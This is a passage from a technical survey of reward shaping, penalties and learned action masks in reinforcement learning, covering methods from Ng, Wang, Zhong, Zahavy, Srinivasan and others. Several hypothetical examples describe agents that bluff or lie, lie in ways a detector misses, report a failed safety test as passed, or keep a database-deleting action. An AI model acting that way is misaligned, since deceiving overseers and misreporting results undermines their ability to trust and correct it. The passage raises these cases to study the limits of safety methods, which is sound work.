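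$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The agent gets a bonus for moving to a state with higher potential and loses the same amount, apart from discounting, when it moves back, so it no longer gains reward by riding in circles.

The general argument takes one line of algebra, which Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out for an episode that visits the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*_N. The extra rewards add up to

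$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because the potential added on arrival in each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

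For the same reason, this kind of shaping can't forbid an action. It lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*). In the invented bluffing example from the beginning, bluffing was worth 5.85 and honest play 5.4. With a potential of 2, they are worth 3.85 and 3.4, so the agent still bluffs. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that this shaping has the same effect as a different choice of initial Q-values, so it can give the agent a better first guess but doesn't change its goal.

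The potential needs to be 0 wherever an episode stops, including episodes that the program cuts off after a fixed number of steps. This condition is easy to overlook, and without it shaping can change which final state the agent prefers. In an example from Grześ, one final state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards for reaching them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the one with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

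The method's practical benefit is less certain. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested it on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed, though the results were much less sensitive to the size of the shaping terms than with ordinary shaping.

### Penalties that do change the policy

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any shaping reward without the potential-based form may change which policy is best if the designer knows nothing else about the environment. They present this as a warning, but a designer who wants to stop an agent from lying needs to change which policy is best, and a fixed penalty for each lie does this.

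The right size for a penalty is hard to choose. If it is too small, the agent still tells the most profitable lies, just as it would with too small a negative weight in a strategy mask. If it is too large, the agent may stop exploring, as Huang and Ontañón's agents did with a penalty of 1. The designer finds out only after training whether a guess was right. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids the guess by adjusting the penalty until the agent stays within a stated limit.

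Rewarding good behaviour instead of penalising bad behaviour brings back the bicycle problem. Suppose a designer gives an agent a reward of 1 for each honest claim in Coup and 10 for winning. Ten extra honest claims are worth as much as a victory, so the agent may do better by prolonging the game than by winning it. A penalty on lies doesn't create this incentive, but the agent can still get around it, for example by telling lies that the detector misses.

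Reboul and colleagues object to penalties on different grounds. Whether an action is permitted is usually a fixed fact, which an agent could learn from a single attempt, whereas rewards are often random and the agent has to average many of them. A penalty mixes the two, so the noise in the reward obscures whether the action is permitted. They call the approach "fundamentally flawed" as a way of learning what is permitted. Their objection seems right for rules such as "a staircase can't be descended where there is none", but it has less force for behaviour that is undesirable by degrees, where there is no fixed fact to learn.

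### A strategy mask as a reshaped reward

Training under a fixed strategy mask is also a form of reward shaping, since the convergence theorem shows that it amounts to ordinary Q-learning on the reward *r*·*m*. A weight of −2 on Lie is a penalty of 2 for each successful lie and has the same weaknesses as any other penalty.

Keane and colleagues, by contrast, store the component values separately. If a penalty of 2 proves too small, a designer has to retrain a standard agent, whereas a user of a strategy mask can change the weight to −3 and observe the effect.

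The telescoping argument also shows that some reward components cannot steer the agent, whatever their weight. If a component has the potential-based form, with a potential of 0 at the end, its component value is −Φ(*s*) for every action in state *s* and under every policy. Changing its weight adds the same amount to every action's total value in that state, so the agent's choices stay the same. This applies when a designer splits a reward that already contains such a shaping term.

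### Choosing between them

| Approach | What it guarantees | What the designer must supply | Cost of a change | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action mask or shield | The agent never takes a removed action while the mask is on | A rule or model that identifies forbidden actions before each decision | No retraining, though performance may suffer without it | It removes a useful action or misses a harmful one |
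| Potential-based shaping | The best policy stays the same | A rough estimate of how promising each state is | Retraining | It hardly speeds up learning, or final states have the wrong potential |
| Penalty in the reward | No limit on individual actions | A way to detect the behaviour during training, and the size of the penalty | Retraining | The agent pays the penalty, stops exploring or finds a loophole |
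| Strategy mask | No limit on individual actions | A way to detect the behaviour during training, and a weight | No retraining | As for a penalty, plus errors in the stored values |

The choice between these methods often depends on when a forbidden action can be recognised. An action mask requires knowing whether an action is forbidden before the agent takes it, for as long as the agent is in use. A penalty or a strategy mask requires that judgement only during training, and it can come after the action. For example, a reviewer who can recognise a lie only after the cards are revealed can help train an agent with a penalty but can't operate an action mask.

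Where both kinds of information are available, an action mask is the natural choice for behaviour that must never happen. But adding one to a trained agent can make it choose badly at earlier steps, a drawback the table doesn't show. In a variant of the earlier Left/Right example, Left ends the game with values (Win, Lie) of (3, 0), and Right leads to a choice between a lie worth (5, 1) and an honest move worth (1, 0). An agent trained to win stores (5, 1) for Right. If a user then adds an action mask that removes the lie, the agent still goes right, expecting 5, but has to make the honest move for 1, when going left would have given it 3.

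A strategy mask can prevent this, because the stored value of Right includes the later lie. Under the weights (1, −3), Right totals 2, so the agent goes left and scores 3. The strategy mask alone would still let the agent lie if it reached the second choice, where the lie totals 2 and the honest move 1. With both masks, the agent avoids that position and can't lie if it ends up there. The user still has to guess a large enough negative weight, since with −1 on Lie the agent would go right again. Retraining with the action mask in place removes the need to guess, because the agent then learns that Right is worth only 1.

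## Learning which actions are redundant in each state

Writing a mask by hand requires knowing the task well, and with thousands of actions even an expert may struggle. In *Learning State-Specific Action Masks for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) train a mask model to learn from the agent's experience which actions are redundant in each state. The model removes actions that duplicate another action or change nothing. One of their motivating cases is crude oil scheduling, which involves more than 2,500 possible actions a day.

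### When two actions are duplicates

Wang and colleagues call two actions equivalent in a state if both give the same reward and lead to each possible next state with the same probability. They adapt this definition from bisimulation, an older test of whether two states are equivalent. Actions have to be compared separately in each state because few are equivalent in all of them. In a maze, moving up and moving right usually have different results, but in the top right corner both leave the agent where it is.

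Since predicted outcomes rarely match exactly, the method uses a distance:

$$d(a_i,a_j\mid s)=\big|r(s,a_i)-r(s,a_j)\big|+\big|p(\cdot\mid s,a_i)-p(\cdot\mid s,a_j)\big|.$$

The distance is 0 for exact duplicates, and the method also merges actions whose distance is below a small tolerance ε.

Removing duplicate actions does not change the best achievable return, provided that one action from each group of equivalent actions remains. A Q-value depends on the action only through the reward and the next state, so two equivalent actions have the same Q-value under every policy. If an optimal policy takes one with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.3, a policy that takes the first with probability 0.5 and never takes the second achieves the same return.

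For near duplicates there is a gap, which the definition of the Q-value limits to

$$\big|Q(s,a_i)-Q(s,a_j)\big|\le\big|r(s,a_i)-r(s,a_j)\big|+\gamma\,\big|\mathbb E_{a_i}V(s')-\mathbb E_{a_j}V(s')\big|.$$

The last term compares the values of the next states, which Wang and colleagues' distance does not measure. They assume that similar states respond to actions in similar ways. This assumption fails at the edge of a cliff, where two steps may end a few centimetres apart, one on the ground and one in the air.

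Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, uses a stricter distance that can require two next states to have similar futures to count as close. This distance bounds the difference in value but is harder to compute, and the tests used only small tabular problems. In one, a simulated taxi, the agent reached optimal performance with an effective 24% of the actions and 66% of the states.

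### Training the mask model

The algorithm trains two models on the agent's recorded steps, one to predict the next state and one to predict the reward. For each state in a batch, it predicts the next state and reward for every action and joins each pair into one vector. It also creates a vector from the current state and a reward of 0 to represent nothing happening.

DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, groups the vectors that lie close together. In each group, the action that comes first in the action list gets the label 1 and the others get 0. If a group contains the extra vector, all the actions in that group get 0.

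Suppose an agent is in the top right corner of a maze, at position (1, 1). Each step covers 0.25 and costs 0.05, and a diagonal move slides along the wall. With Wang and colleagues' tolerance of 0.1, the labels are:

| Action, in list order | Predicted position | Predicted reward | Group | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | (1, 1) | −0.05 | A | 0 |
| Right | (1, 1) | −0.05 | A | 0 |
| Down | (1, 0.75) | −0.05 | B | 1 |
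| Left | (0.75, 1) | −0.05 | C | 1 |
| Up and left | (0.75, 1) | −0.05 | C | 0 |
| Extra vector | (1, 1) | 0 | A | none |

Up and Right are both only 0.05 away from the extra vector, so the method removes them. It also removes "Up and left", which duplicates Left and comes later in the list. The agent keeps Down and Left, the same actions a person would choose.

The result depends on the tolerance. At 0.04, Up and Right would form a group that excludes the extra vector, and the method would keep Up. At 0.3, Down and Left would join the extra vector's group, and the agent would have no actions left. Wang and colleagues set DBSCAN's minimum group size to 1, so groups can also grow by chaining. If each of ten outcomes is 0.09 from the next, all ten end up in one group, even though the first and last may be 0.81 apart.

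The mask model is a neural network that learns to reproduce these labels. For each action, it outputs the probability that the mask entry is 1 rather than 0, then samples a mask from these probabilities. Training makes a mask less likely in proportion to the number of entries it gets wrong. Once trained, the model produces a mask in one pass, without predicting and clustering the outcomes of every action. It works with both DQN and PPO, a policy-gradient method. However, the formulas in the paper's appendix multiply the scores by the mask, which can cause the error described in the previous section.

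Another weakness is that the transition model predicts a single next state, while the definition of equivalence compares probabilities. If an action moves the agent one step left or one step right with equal probability, a model trained to minimise squared error would predict the average, which is the agent's current position. The method would then wrongly remove the action as one that does nothing.

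### What the learned masks achieved

In the maze experiments, the agent has 10 or 12 evenly spaced thrusters and can switch each one on or off, which gives 1,024 or 4,096 actions. Many are duplicates because opposite thrusters cancel out. If the agent moves by the sum of the active thrusts, the 1,024 actions produce only 211 different movements and the 4,096 produce 361. When the number of actions rose from 1,024 to 4,096, an ordinary DQN's total reward fell by nearly 40, but with the learned mask it fell by only 2. In the starting state of the smaller task, the mask kept 53 of the 1,024 actions.

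The next test used simplified versions of two Atari games, Breakout and Asterix. Both have 18 actions, but only 3 matter in Breakout and 5 in Asterix. The mask raised the score by 85% in Breakout and 35% in Asterix, to about the level of agents given only the useful actions. However, the Breakout gain was 0.55 points, which implies a rise from about 0.65 to 1.2 bricks per game. Wang and colleagues also used one mask for all states in these games, so the results provide little evidence about state-specific masks.

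The third test was μRTS, the small strategy game that Huang and Ontañón used. On a 4 × 4 map, PPO reached a return of about 30 without a mask, 35 with the learned mask and 40 with the hand-made one. The learned mask removed only about 45% of the invalid actions by the end of training. Huang and Ontañón's agents had also reached 40 on a map of this size with only a small penalty, so the learned mask was not obviously the better choice. The learned mask would be most useful on larger maps, where penalties failed, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it on those.

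The paper also reports how much time the mask saved. Subtracting the savings from the original training times gives the time a masked agent needed to match the ordinary agent's final score:

| Task | Ordinary agent | Masked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, 1,024 actions | 10.3 min | 2.5 min |
| Maze, 4,096 actions | 24.4 min | 6.6 min |
| Breakout | 27.0 min | 4.5 min |
| Asterix | 45.3 min | 31.0 min |
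| μRTS | 10.8 min | 7.7 min |

These figures overstate the method's benefit because the masked agents started with a finished mask. Wang and colleagues trained the mask model first, saved it and then trained a new policy, and the times do not appear to include the first stage. The method would save time for someone who reuses the mask, but perhaps not for someone who trains a single agent.

### Measuring similarity with an inverse model

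Predicting the next state is hard when it is an image. *No Prior Mask* (Zhong, Yang and Zhao, 2024) avoids this with an inverse model, which predicts the action the agent took from the states before and after it. If two actions have the same effect, the model can't distinguish them.

They measure the difference between two actions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Bayes' rule turns this comparison of next states into a comparison of guesses about actions:

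$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a_i)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s,a_j)\big)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a_i)}\left[\log\frac{P^\pi(a_i\mid s,s')}{\pi(a_i\mid s)}-\log\frac{P^\pi(a_j\mid s,s')}{\pi(a_j\mid s)}\right].$$

Say an agent picks Up, Down, Left, Right and a second copy of Right with probability 0.2 each. After a step to the right, a good inverse model gives each copy of Right a probability of 0.5. Both logarithms are then log(0.5/0.2) = log 2.5, so their difference is 0 and the two copies are redundant. Left gets a probability near 0, so its distance from Right is very large.

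Zhong and colleagues prove that merging actions with a divergence below ε changes the value of a policy by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\epsilon}.$$

With Zhong and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and an ε of 0.1, the limit is about 4,400. No policy in such a task can have a value above 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. The limit falls below 100 only when ε is less than about 0.00005, and they recommend 0.05 to 0.5, so the support for the method comes from its experiments.

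They compared it with an earlier method from *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021). That method leaves every action available and changes the objective. Many algorithms give the agent a bonus for varying its actions. If two of three actions lead to the same state, that bonus pushes the agent there two-thirds of the time. Baram and colleagues reward variety in the next state, so the agent would go to each of the two states half the time.

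In a four-room maze with up to 32 copies of the action Right, an ordinary DQN learned more slowly or collapsed as the number of copies grew. The earlier method also got worse with many copies, but the agent with Zhong and colleagues' mask still learned quickly. They also tried a soft mask, which made an action less likely the more it resembled the others, but training was slower than when they removed duplicates entirely.

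The inverse model learns without reward from the task, so a mask can carry over to other tasks in the same environment. A mask trained while an agent looked for a green box also helped agents look for a red ball or a grey key. However, the method can't distinguish two actions that lead to the same state but earn different rewards. Zhong and colleagues exclude this case from their theory by assuming that rewards depend only on the state.

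### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* builds on this approach. It forms the same groups, then scores each action by how much its next-state distribution differs from the average under the current policy, and keeps the actions whose scores make up a large enough share of their group's total. Its method outperformed Zhong and colleagues' in mazes with 64 and 128 actions, in a set of small grid worlds and in three Atari games.

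If two actions are exact duplicates, they have equal scores, so each has a share of one half. The rule as written would then remove both at a threshold of 0.8, which worked best in the paper's comparison. Presumably small errors in the estimates often break the tie.

The same paper found that in the grid worlds, picking a random action from each group worked better than always keeping the first. The choice shouldn't matter when the actions are exact duplicates, so the groups probably contained actions that were only similar. A related problem arises in tree search, where a program looks ahead by simulating many sequences of moves. *Investigating Intra-Abstraction Policies For Non-exact Abstraction Algorithms* (Schmöcker, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn, 2025) found that earlier programs had been choosing at random among grouped actions without anyone noticing, and that several other rules did better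 in most of its tests.

Requiring equal rewards can also be too strict. If two actions lead to the same state but one gives 1 less reward, its value is 1 lower, so a program can learn both values from the same data. *Grouping Nodes With Known Value Differences* (Schmöcker, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn, 2025) groups such actions and keeps track of the difference.

Agents for unfamiliar games use a simpler version of the idea. StochasticGoose won ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* in August 2025 with a score of 12.58%. Its lead developer, Smit, explains in *ARC-AGI Challenge 3* that a network predicts which actions will change the screen and the agent favours those. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes an agent that predicts the next screen for each untried action and merges the actions whose predictions are identical.

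### Redundant actions and unwanted actions

All these methods are designed to speed up learning, and none of them uses information about which behaviour is unwanted. Suppose an agent must report the result of a safety test, and its action list has "passed" first and "failed" second. The state records only that the agent sent a report, and both reports earn the same reward. When the test has failed, the two still have the same modelled outcome, so Wang and colleagues' method keeps "passed", the first in the list, and removes the honest answer. If "failed" came first, the agent would report every test as failed.

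The optimal return is the same in both cases, as the proof shows. But the proof covers only the reward, and the reward here does not depend on honesty.

If the lie affects what happens next, for example because an opponent believes it, the two reports have different outcomes and the method keeps both. The agent can then lie whenever doing so increases its reward. The method is also likely to keep destructive actions, because few other actions have the same result. An agent that can delete a database probably has only one action that does so, and that action gets its own group.

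A reward that penalises the unwanted behaviour helps only if the penalty exceeds the tolerance. In Wang and colleagues' maze, the penalty for hitting a block is 0.1, the same as the tolerance. Two moves that end in nearly the same place, one with a collision and one without, could easily fall into the same group, and the method would keep whichever came first.

Such a mask can remove an action that the agent would need under a different strategy mask. Suppose a designer trains with a weight of 1 on Win and 0 on Lie, and the redundancy test uses the weighted reward. The honest and the false report then count as equivalent, and the test may remove the honest one. If a user later sets the weight on Lie to −1, the agent can't switch to the honest report because it is no longer available. Comparing the full list of reward components would prevent this, since the two reports differ by 1 on Lie.

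Redundancy could still help a little with steering. A designer can replace the rule that keeps the first action in each group with one that keeps the most honest action. When the actions are exact duplicates, this does not reduce the reward. But the new rule only chooses among redundant actions, and it needs some way to recognise the honest one, which the redundancy test does not provide.

### Removing the option to do nothing

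Wang and colleagues deliberately remove every action that leaves the state unchanged. Their proof doesn't cover this, because no member of that group of actions remains. Whether the removal does harm depends on the other actions. Let *V* be the value of a state when all actions are available, and suppose that waiting earns nothing and changes nothing. Waiting once is worth γ*V*. If *V* is positive, γ*V* is smaller than *V*, so some other action must be better and removing waiting does no harm. If every other action has a negative value, the best policy is to wait forever and earn 0, but the mask forces the agent to choose an action with a negative value.

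The mask does harm in states where doing nothing is the safe choice, such as when a robot is on a narrow ledge and every step risks a fall. It also tends to remove the most natural fallback action for a safety mask.

The problem is smaller when the state changes even if the agent does nothing. In Breakout the ball keeps moving while the paddle stays still, so waiting does not count as having no effect. Zhong and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping one action from every group, including the group that changes nothing. In the Atari game Demon Attack, when the player has no bullets and can only move sideways, their method sorts the 18 actions into moving left, moving right and doing nothing, and keeps one of each.

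*AUPO* (2025), another method for tree search, groups actions by the rewards that follow them, which can also distinguish waiting from other actions. In a simulated computer network where every action except waiting reboots a machine and lowers the reward, it easily separates waiting from the rest. If a designer still wants to use Wang and colleagues' method, the simplest fix is to exempt waiting from the mask, which adds only one action to each state.

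## Learning which actions are invalid or forbidden in each state

A mask model needs labels to learn which actions are forbidden, not merely redundant. These labels can come from failed attempts, accidents, rules available only during training, or a language model. Their source largely determines how many forbidden actions the agent must take before it learns to avoid them.

### Learning from failed attempts

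In text adventure games, a player who tries an impossible command, such as climbing a tree where there isn't one, gets a message in reply. Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, turned such replies into an elimination signal, which is 1 if the agent should not have tried the action and 0 otherwise. One network learns Q-values as usual, and another learns to predict the signal. The agent uses these predictions to eliminate actions, then explores, acts and computes its training targets using only the rest.

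The difficulty is knowing when to drop an action. The signal may be noisy, and a command that fails in one room may be essential in the next. Zahavy and colleagues therefore use a confidence bound. Let *x*(*s*) be a list of features describing the state, $\hat\theta_a$ the fitted weights that predict the signal for action *a*, and *V*ₐ a matrix that grows as the agent tries *a* in more states. The agent drops *a* in state *s* if

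$$\hat\theta_a^{\top}x(s)-\sqrt{\beta\,x(s)^{\top}V_a^{-1}x(s)}\;>\;\ell .$$

The first term is the predicted signal. The square root is a margin of error, which shrinks as the agent gains experience of similar states, and ℓ is the highest average signal that a valid action can have.

Suppose there is only one state, with a single feature equal to 1, and *V* starts at 1. After *n* failures in a row, the prediction is *n*/(*n* + 1) and the margin is the square root of β/(*n* + 1). With the settings from the experiments, β = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.6, the prediction minus the margin is 0.59 after six failures and 0.625 after seven. The agent therefore drops the action after the seventh failure.

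Zahavy and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this rule never drops a valid action. Q-learning then converges to the optimal values for the valid actions, and the agent tries each invalid one only a limited number of times. The proof assumes that the average signal is a linear function of the features and requires a β that rises slowly over time. The experiments used a fixed β and features from a network that was still learning, so the guarantee motivates the method but doesn't strictly apply to the agent they tested.

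In one quest from the game Zork, the agent had 215 actions to choose from and performed about as well as an agent restricted to 35 relevant ones. In the full game, with 131 actions, it scored 39 after a million steps, compared with 13.5 for an earlier program with about 150 actions. With 1,227 actions, it scored 16. The maximum score is 350, so none of these programs came close to finishing the game.

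Zahavy and colleagues count an action as invalid only if no optimal policy would use it, so removing it doesn't reduce the best return the agent can achieve. A lie that wins a game of Coup doesn't fit this definition. A designer could still send a signal of 1 for every lie, and the agent would learn the best policy among the remaining actions, but only after telling a number of lies.

The signal can also be used to lower Q-values. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019) does this and describes it as the main difference from the work on Zork. The choice matters if the agent's estimates are poor, because the agent can still choose an action whose Q-value has been lowered, but not one that has been removed, even if its Q-value is inflated.

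### Known rules, unknown states

Sometimes the designer can state a rule, but the agent can't tell whether it applies. In Sudoku, a player may not write a 1 in a row that already contains a 1. If the agent sees only a picture of handwritten digits, it has to read the digits before it can use the rule.

Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to read the digits in a picture of a board, using only labels for whether a move broke the rules. For each picture, the network assigns a probability to every candidate board, and a logical circuit sets the probability of impossible boards to zero. The predicted chance that a move is legal is the total probability of the boards on which it would be legal. Training compares this prediction with the label, and the network gradually learns to recognize the digits.

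On the largest picture puzzle, a 5 × 5 board with 125 actions, Han and colleagues' method made an illegal move in 2.5% of episodes. The figure was 53.7% for a method that learns a soft action mask, and 100% for both ordinary PPO and a version with an adjustable penalty on violations. Using the known rules also lets their method learn more from each mistake. After training on a single illegal move, it lowered the probabilities of four related moves, while the penalty method lowered the probability of that move only.

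The agent builds the mask from only the most probable board. Suppose the network gives a digit a 60% chance of being a 1 and a 40% chance of being a 4. The agent treats it as a 1, so it can't write another 1 in that row but can write a 4. If the digit is actually a 4, both kinds of mask error occur, because the mask blocks a 1 that may be legal and allows a 4 that is illegal. Such errors are most common early in training, before the network has learned to recognize digits.

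Han and colleagues write that "infeasible" actions could also be unsafe or unethical ones, but they test only on puzzles with exact rules and leave unknown or incorrect rules to future work.

### Learning from accidents

A robot's designer may not be able to list the dangerous movements but can easily tell when the robot has fallen over. In *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), the label is 1 for a state in which an accident has happened and 0 for any other. A network called a safety critic learns the discounted probability that an action will lead to an accident. If *I*(*s*) is the label, then

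$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb E\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big].$$

The action mask removes an action if this value exceeds a threshold ε. Since the value includes later accidents, the mask accounts for them, much as a shield does, but it requires experience of accidents rather than a model. Srinivasan and colleagues collect that experience in an easier setting where accidents are tolerable, such as a simulator, then use the critic while the agent learns a harder task.

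A safety critic is essentially a component value for accidents, with a threshold instead of a weight. In the earlier example with states A and B, a weight of −2 on Lie stopped the agent from lying only in the state where it had less to win. Lying had a Lie value of 1 in both states, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it in both, regardless of how much the agent could win.

But like any component value, the critic's estimate depends on what the agent does next. Srinivasan and colleagues found that a critic trained on a reckless agent's behaviour is too pessimistic, because even a cautious step looks dangerous if reckless steps usually follow it. They therefore train the critic on data collected while the agent's mask is applied. Putting a threshold on the stored values of a strategy-masking agent would cause the same problem. In the Left/Right example, Right has a Lie value of 1 only because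 the old policy lied afterwards, so the threshold would block Right even if the agent could then play honestly.

Discounting also causes a problem because it makes distant accidents count for very little. With a discount factor of 0.9, an accident that is certain to happen 29 steps later has a value of 0.047, which is low enough to pass a threshold of 0.05. The threshold is therefore not a plain limit on the probability of an accident.

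Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the mask keeps the discounted risk below the threshold if the critic is exact, its training data cover everything the agent later encounters, and every safe state has a safe action. They also assume that each action's probability of leading to an accident is either zero or at least the threshold. They say their experiments don't rely on these assumptions. If every action the agent samples has an estimated risk above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimate, which in practice usually steadied the robot.

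While learning to run faster, a simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time with the mask and about three times as often without it. In a task where a robot hand turns a cube, the masked agent dropped the cube least often, but the unmasked agent performed better because the mask was too cautious. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and could cross the bridge with a threshold of 0.2.

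### How agents unlearn actions they will need

The methods so far let the agent try invalid actions and learn from the result. Zabounidis and colleagues show that, besides wasting attempts, this can teach the agent to avoid an action everywhere before it reaches the one place where the action is needed.

For example, an agent might explore a corridor where the action "descend" works only on the staircase at the far end. Elsewhere in the corridor, "descend" achieves nothing, so training lowers the action's score. Because the network shares parameters between states, this also lowers the action's score on the staircase. By the time the agent gets there, it rarely tries to descend.

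Their theorem covers policies in which each action's score is a weighted sum of the state's features φ(*s*). Let *s*\* be the staircase, *n* the number of actions and η the learning rate. The advantage *A*(*s*, *a*) is how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that state. If the agent starts with equal probabilities and hasn't yet reached *s*\* after *T* training steps, then

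$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\le\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},\qquad K_T=\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1}\eta\;\phi(s^*)^{\top}\,\mathbb E_s\big[\pi_\tau(a\mid s)\,|A_\tau(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big].$$

*K* is the total amount by which training in the corridor has lowered the score of "descend" on the staircase. Each training step changes the actions' scores by amounts that add up to zero, so their average stays the same. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, the sum of exponentials in the softmax can't fall below its starting level, which is *n* times the exponential of the starting score. The score of "descend" has fallen by *K*, so its probability is at most *e*⁻ᴷ/*n*. With 43 actions, the probability starts at 0.023, and a *K* of 5 lowers it to 0.00016 or less.

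The theorem requires that the action be worse than some valid action in every state the agent visits, and that the features of *s*\* overlap with those of the visited states. The second condition fails if the network already represents the staircase as completely different from those states.

The bound is exponential in *K*, although Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps. Each step increases *K* in proportion to the action's current probability in the corridor, so *K* grows more slowly as the action becomes rarer there. If the action's disadvantage stays constant and the other scores hardly move, its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/*T*. Even this slower decline is a problem for an agent that needs a hundred million steps to find the stairs.

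Many algorithms add a bonus for keeping the policy random. The theorem gives a minimum probability for this case, $\exp\!\big(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma))\big)$, where β is now the size of the bonus. With two of the tested models' settings, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and a maximum reward of 1, the minimum is *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is too small to offer any protection.

The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors, the probability of "descend" on a usable staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames, until the agent had come across enough staircases to relearn the action. Invalid actions in Craftax do nothing and carry no penalty, so the lost time alone was enough to suppress "descend". An explicit penalty would presumably suppress it further, which fits the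 poor results of penalties in the earlier experiments.

An action mask prevents this because a removed action does not affect the gradient. With the mask, the probability of "descend" on staircases stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

### Training a classifier to replace the true mask

A masked agent avoids this but doesn't learn to tell valid actions from invalid ones. If the true masks are available in a simulator but not on a real robot, the agent needs a substitute.

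Zabounidis and colleagues add a small classifier for each action to the agent's network, which predicts from the current state whether that action is valid. They train the classifiers to match the true mask. Because the classifiers share most of the network with the policy, training them also changes the features that the policy uses. After training, any action with a predicted probability of validity above 0.5 stays available.

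Only 5 to 8 of the 43 actions in Craftax are typically valid at once. A classifier that always answered "invalid" would be right more than 80% of the time. A standard remedy called focal loss gives more weight to examples that the classifier finds hard, but it ignores whether a mistake would change what the agent does. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore multiply in a further weight, based on the KL divergence between the policy with the true mask and the policy with the predicted one:

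$$w_a(s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\big|\log\pi^{\text{true}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi^{\text{predicted}}(a\mid s)\big| .$$

The weight is large if the classifier wrongly removes an action that the agent would take 90% of the time, and small if the agent would take it 1% of the time. The calculation gives masked actions a tiny probability because a probability of zero would make the logarithm infinite.

The table shows average Craftax scores for three network sizes. The agents in the second and third columns of scores trained with true masks only, and those in the last two also had the classifier.

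| Network | Never masked | Masked, tested with true masks | Masked, tested with an untrained predictor | With classifier, true masks | With classifier, predicted masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 43.9 | 45.6 | −0.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | −0.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Simplest | 26.9 | 30.4 | −0.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 |

The classifier works as a substitute, but it needs the extra weighting. With focal loss alone, the largest network scored only 21.2 using predicted masks.

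The agent loses 0.1 for each point of health, so it would score −0.9 by achieving nothing and losing nine points. This score is less informative than it looks, because an untrained predictor removes actions more or less arbitrarily, and no agent could do well under such a mask. By contrast, Huang and Ontañón's agents played with no mask after masked training and kept a good part of their performance.

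In a fairer comparison, an agent trained with true masks and a classifier did about as well with predicted masks as an agent that never had a mask (43.2 and 43.9). Zabounidis and colleagues also trained the classifier without masking the agent. It reached the same 99% accuracy, and the agents trained with and without masks performed equally well with predicted masks. So the true masks made learning faster and more stable, but they did not produce a better final agent for a setting without them.

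The paper also reports that the classifier improves performance for every network tested when true masks are available. In Craftax, however, only the largest network improved. The other two scored slightly lower with the classifier than without it, though the differences for the simplest network are within the variation between runs.

Each state requires 43 predictions, so at 99% accuracy about 35% of states would contain at least one error if the errors were independent. Most of these errors don't matter in a game, because the weighting concentrates on actions the agent is likely to take. This is the wrong priority for safety, because a catastrophic action that the agent rarely favours gets a small weight, and training then does little to correct the classifier's mistakes about it. A designer would need to weight mistakes by the harm they could do as well as by their effect on the policy.

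The labels in Craftax come from rules that Zabounidis and colleagues wrote by hand to match the game's code. The classifier therefore learns to recognise when a known rule applies and doesn't discover new rules.

### How many attempts it takes to learn a mask

If nobody can write the rules down in advance, the agent has to learn the mask by trying actions. Reboul and colleagues ask how much reward the agent must lose in doing so. Their motivating examples include civil engineering, where each action refines a design and checking whether the result is allowed requires a long simulation.

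They assume that every state-action pair has a known list of *d* features and that an unknown vector *u* turns these features into a score. An action is valid if its score is positive. Trying an action reveals its exact score, and trying an invalid one ends the episode with no further reward.

The assumption that the agent sees exact scores is strong, and it greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose there are two features and *u* has a length of at most 1. An action with features (1, 0) scores 0.6, so the first entry of *u* is 0.6 and the second must lie between −0.8 and 0.8. The agent can then tell that an action with features (2, 1) is valid, because its score is at least 0.4. If an action with features (0, 1) scores −0.2, the agent knows *u* completely and needs no more tests. With only "valid" or "invalid" labels, the agent would have learned just the sign of each entry.

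Each informative attempt settles one direction in the space of features, so a sensible agent makes at most *d* mistakes. If an episode has *H* steps with a reward of at most 1 each, a mistake costs at most *H*. Reboul and colleagues show that an optimistic agent, which always follows the best plan that could still turn out to be valid, loses at most *H* × min(*T*, *d*) over *T* episodes. They also construct a problem on which every algorithm loses at least

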